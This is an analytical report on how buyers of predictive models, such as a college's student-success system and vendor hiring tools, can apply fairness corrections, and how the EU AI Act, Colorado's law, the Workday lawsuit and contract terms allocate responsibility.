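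A positive prediction here is that the student will finish on time. The system flags everyone else for an advisor. A false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time and may resent being singled out.

McConvey and colleagues applied six corrections, separately for age, gender and residency. The table gives the results for residency.

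| Correction | How it works | Predictions changed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| GetFair | Moves a single cutoff for everyone | 942 | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates the scores within each group | 0 | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| Reject option | Reassigns uncertain cases according to group | 1,141 | 71.3% | 92.1% |
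| Bias scores | Reverses predictions with a high estimated bias | 76 | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces some predictions with those of a second model | 706 | 75.6% | 95.6% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets group cutoffs so that half of each group is positive | 15,485 | 47.0% | 43.6% |

The published error rates imply that about 66% of domestic and 84% of international students in the test set succeeded. This gap is slightly larger than the original predicted gap of 16 percentage points, so the predicted gap is not in itself a sign of a biased model.

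### When group size stands in for disadvantage

Two of the corrections widened the gap. For students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where the model is least certain, the reject option gives a positive prediction to those in the disadvantaged group and a negative one to the rest. Someone has to specify which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' code picked the smallest, which was international students. As a result, their rate of positive predictions rose from 0.916 to 0.921, while the rate for domestic students fell from 0.756 to 0.713.

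Bias mitigation went wrong in the same way. The original method queries the model to see how a prediction would change if the student belonged to a different group. The simulated contract ruled out such queries, so the researchers trained logistic regressions on the college's data instead. In each of 20 runs with different random seeds, the method changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

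McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lowest rate of positive predictions. Bias mitigation made no changes, because other parts of the adapted method also assumed that the group to correct was a minority. The reject option now favoured domestic students and narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points. Each cell below gives the figure for domestic students, then international students.

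| | Before correction | Reject option, smallest group | Reject option, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed | 75.6% / 91.6% | 71.3% / 92.1% | 79.4% / 88.1% |
| Successful students correctly predicted | 92.1% / 98.1% | 88.3% / 98.3% | 94.8% / 95.7% |
| Struggling students missed | 43.8% / 56.3% | 38.4% / 58.2% | 49.9% / 46.2% |

The paper stresses that the system missed more struggling domestic students after the rerun. By the published rates, it missed about 510 more of them and about 280 fewer struggling international students. It also flagged about 300 fewer students in total, which probably explains some of the extra misses. But the rerun improved fairness more than the paper's discussion suggests. The gap in true positive rates fell from 6.0 points to 0.9, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 12.5 points to 3.7 and changed direction. Accuracy fell by only about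 0.4 points, from 84.0%. The result is fairly close to equalized odds, and the rerun used nothing that the vendor would have had to disclose.

Which group was ahead is also debatable. The paper counts a prediction of success as the favourable result, and by that measure international students had the advantage. But students predicted to succeed get no call from an advisor, and before any correction the system missed a larger share of struggling international students than of struggling domestic ones. A college that cares most about reaching students in trouble would want to flag more international students, which the rerun happened to do. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate of positive predictions doesn't establish who is disadvantaged, and suggest that a college settle the question with its staff and students.

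### Fairness theatre and advisors' time

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the fairness figures on an institution's dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Corrections that change almost nothing, such as the decoupled classifiers, don't count, because they don't improve the figures.

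Their clearest example is the bias-score method applied to gender, with equal opportunity as the goal:

| | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students correctly predicted | 96.6% → 99.8% | 93.1% → 99.5% |
| Struggling students missed | 56.1% → 83.7% | 40.6% → 73.4% |

The gap in the first row nearly disappears, so a dashboard that tracks equal opportunity would show that the correction worked. But the method narrowed the gap by predicting that almost every student would succeed, so advisors would no longer hear about most of the students who needed them.

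Group-balanced conformal prediction had the opposite problem. It came closest to statistical parity by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term, up from about 35 at the original flag rate. Advisors could no longer use the flags to decide whom to see first. A lender can often raise money to approve more loans, but a college can't quickly hire more advisors, so a correction there has to keep the number of flags roughly constant.

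### Which failures came from the lack of access

The paper attributes much of this to procurement, since the contract gives the college only the model's outputs, but most of the failures have a simpler cause.

The researchers chose the rule about group size. A college could have caught the mistake by comparing each group's rate of positive predictions, which needs only the scores and group labels it already has. The researchers also chose the 50% target, which caused the large increase in flags. Before correction, about 82% of students had positive predictions, and using that figure as the target for every group would have kept the total number of flags the same.

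The bias-score method failed partly because the researchers estimated each student's gender from the score alone. Two students with the same score therefore always got the same decision, and the method could not raise the rate for men without raising it for women too. The college had recorded gender for nearly everyone, so there was no need to estimate it. Equal opportunity was also a poor goal here because it equalizes the rate at which successful students avoid a needless flag, while the more serious harm falls on struggling students whom the system misses.

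Lack of access hampered bias mitigation because the college could not make the queries that mitigation needed. It may also have kept the college from finding useful remedies, such as dropping a feature that skews the model's predictions for one group.

Other problems would remain even if the college owned the model. It still couldn't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, because base rates differ between groups, and very small groups would still be hard to serve. The test set contained only 42 students in the "unknown gender" category, which combines non-binary students with those who gave no answer. The rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and that the model correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18. Three of the methods raised the group's true positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a gain of one student each.

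Two missing comparisons make it hard to say how much the college loses by buying its model. The six methods don't include the standard correction, which uses outcomes to fit a separate threshold for each group and achieve equal opportunity or equalized odds. The college had the scores, group labels and outcomes needed for this. The researchers also didn't compare the six corrections with a replica retrained under a fairness constraint, although they had built the replica themselves and could have retrained it. The study therefore shows that careless corrections can do harm, but not that a college with full access would have done better.

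### How far one college's results reach

McConvey and colleagues had no production flag rates or score distributions from the vendor's system, so they couldn't check whether the replica behaves like it. They expect the broader patterns to recur in other systems, though not the exact error rates. These patterns include unstable results for small groups and corrections that help the wrong group when nobody checks which group is disadvantaged. Helping the wrong group depends little on the particular model, because the code chose the group by counting students.

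The replica may have been a favourable case, because the researchers balanced its training data between successful and unsuccessful students, which a vendor might not do. This college's platform was trained on the college's own records to predict success as the college defined it. A college that buys a finished product would have less influence over the model.

The outcome measure is crude because it counts students who transfer to another institution as unsuccessful, along with those who fail. Past advising may also have changed some outcomes, and the college has no record of who received help. The data did not include race or disability, and the researchers could not observe how advisors or students would respond to the corrected flags.

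### Hiring systems with several vendors

The college dealt with one vendor, but an employer's system may combine one company's parser, which extracts information from CVs, with another company's ranking model and a cutoff that the employer sets. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the research on such systems and the laws that apply to them, but does not test a system.

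They illustrate the problem with an invented case. An employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months later the platform's vendor buys the company that supplies its matching model. The version now in use differs from the one in the fairness documents. A recruiter notices that the system is rejecting candidates from some groups unusually often. The vendor blames the employer's cutoffs, the employer blames the vendor's model, and nobody can reconstruct the design choices made before the takeover. Even if someone found the cause, three parties would have to coordinate a fix, and no contract specifies who should start.

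Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no party could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated. Their argument is convincing for finding the cause of a disparity but not for measuring it. An employer with group labels doesn't need to know anything about the components to compare the share of applicants from each group who get interviews. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to make this comparison. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. If 30% of men and 22% of women get interviews, the ratio is 73%, and the employer has to justify its procedure whichever component caused the gap.

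A fairness module at the end of the system could also narrow the gap without identifying its cause. But the US ban on separate cutoffs in employment tests largely rules out the simplest modules. American employers therefore have a greater need to find the cause, which requires information from their vendors.

### Whether model providers should remove bias themselves

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue against expecting companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models, to remove bias from them before sale, even though the college's problems might seem to call for this.

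Their first reason is that fairness depends on the use, which the provider doesn't know in advance. The second is that researchers don't yet understand well how bias in a base model carries over to the products customers build on it, so a provider can't be sure its efforts will help. Removing bias can also make a model less useful. For example, finding the clauses in old American property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a house helps undo discrimination, but a model trained never to produce racist language may be unable to do it.

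Raman and colleagues still want providers to fix clear and serious problems, such as training data in which every picture of some group is offensive. They also want providers to study how their training choices affect fairness in later products, and to disclose which organisations use their models and for what. If several employers, lenders and landlords rely on the same model, one person could meet the same error repeatedly, and without disclosure nobody would notice. Deploying organisations should report what they use a model for, whether they have modified it, how it personalises its answers and which groups its users belong to. They should also test the model before and after release. Some of this information could go only to auditors or regulators.

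The water bird experiments in the previous section support part of this argument, because a fairness constraint in the base model limited what a customer could achieve later. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that sells credit scores or ranks job applicants. That vendor knows how its customers will use the output and which groups the law protects, so it has no comparable excuse for leaving the correction to them.

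Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability. A customer that learns about a bias still needs a way to correct it or another vendor to turn to.

### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, the provider of a high-risk system such as a hiring tool must use representative data, document its sources, manage risks and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The deployer must arrange human oversight, monitor the results and tell applicants about the screening. Some deployers must also assess the system's impact. Most of these duties apply from December 2, 2027.

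The roles can shift. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer may become a provider as well if it modifies a system significantly. Article 25 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lists three ways for the deployer of a system to take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

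The third could apply to a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants. The second matters most for fairness modules. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

The Act doesn't say whether adding a fairness module counts as a substantial modification. A lender that adds one to a bought score changes who gets a loan and usually loses some accuracy, which the Act regulates. If the vendor assessed only the uncorrected scores, a regulator could conclude that the lender had substantially modified the system. The lender would then need its own conformity assessment for a model it can't inspect. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate and to supply information and reasonable technical access, but a provider can avoid this by stating clearly that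 customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender would be safer asking the vendor to cover a range of corrections in the vendor's own assessment, so that using one is a planned change.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that the state never implemented, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. The new law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care, among others.

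According to a Taiwanese news report on the law, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), developers must tell deployers what a system is for, its known limits, what kinds of data they trained it on and how to use it properly. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it, and to tell the person how to request a human review.

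In discrimination cases under state law, the vendor and customer share liability according to fault. The vendor is liable only if the customer used the system as intended and the system materially influenced the decision. If the customer corrects the system's scores with a fairness module and the vendor's documents don't mention corrected scores, the vendor could argue that the customer went beyond the intended use and should bear the whole liability.

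Individuals can't sue under the law. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the attorney general had made only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". It is unclear whether enforcement will start on time. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier act, but Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gave January 1 as the deadline.

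Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers cannot cite their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be liable under existing discrimination law for its customers' hiring decisions. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

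More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case. The plaintiffs also want to represent applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse this and to split the age group into individual claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

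Sharma and Molamohammadi describe these same divisions, and Workday cites them as a reason the applicants can't sue together. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data contained no ages. Missing group labels make it hard to prove discrimination as well as to fit a fairness module.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same results (rejection or silence) from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in one of these ways with or without screening software, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether the features affected some groups more than others.

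The hearing on both requests, set for March 9, 2027, concerns whether the applicants can sue as a group, so it won't settle whether Workday discriminated. Until the courts decide how far a vendor is liable, an employer should assume that it remains responsible. Adding its own correction would not remove that responsibility, and might help the vendor argue that the employer made the final decision.

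### What a contract could change

McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require information about training data and features, regular audits, remedies when disparities pass an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. Sharma and Molamohammadi add a log of which version and settings produced each decision, audits at least every quarter and after each update, and an agreement on who fixes a problem, how quickly and at whose expense. For a customer that uses a fairness module, four terms matter most:

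| Term | What the customer should get | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Score access | Scores instead of yes-or-no answers, permission to correct them, and queries with changed inputs | Some corrections don't work without scores or queries |
| Notice of updates | A version number with every score, advance warning, and a period with access to both versions | A module fitted to the old scores may fail on the new ones |
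| Test data | Both versions' scores for the same set of cases | The customer can't measure a new gap until it has made real decisions |
| Audit rights | Tests of the whole system, including the customer's correction, with an agreed limit and a penalty | Each party checks only its own part |

Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers from one group who repaid, and the model's true positive rate for them is about 80%. If the lender tested the old version on these 400 and the new one on another 400, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 percentage points. If both versions score the same 400 people and disagree about 10% of them, the standard error is at most 1.6 points. The lender can do this without showing the vendor any group labels, because it only has to send the files and match the returned scores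 to its own records. In Europe this also avoids the ban on sharing ethnicity data.

Getting these terms may be difficult. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe AI markets where a few large providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, and where switching is expensive for customers. They also warn that an update to a base model can introduce new biases into a product without the customer knowing or being able to reverse it. A single college has little bargaining power against such a provider. Ontario's 24 public colleges might do better by negotiating together, although none of these studies examines that option.

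There is little direct evidence on whether the terms work once a customer has them. Sharma and Molamohammadi say nobody has validated their proposals in practice. McConvey and colleagues state that audit rights often fail because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate only partly, but they base this on earlier work and have no new data.

New York City's experience with compulsory audits is discouraging. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study in which only 5% of employers had posted one, though the law may not have covered some of the others. Another analysis, of 116 audits, found missing demographic data and unclear methods. The law puts every duty on the employer, and vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. An audit clause in the contract would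 stop vendors from refusing on those grounds, but only customers with enough bargaining power could get one.

Meta's housing ads are a more encouraging case. Meta met the numerical targets in its settlement even though the outside reviewer saw only totals. The same software corrected much less of the skew in job and credit ads, which had no targets. A customer therefore probably benefits less from a right to inspect the vendor's system than from a limit on the measured gap that it can check from its own records, with a penalty for exceeding the limit.
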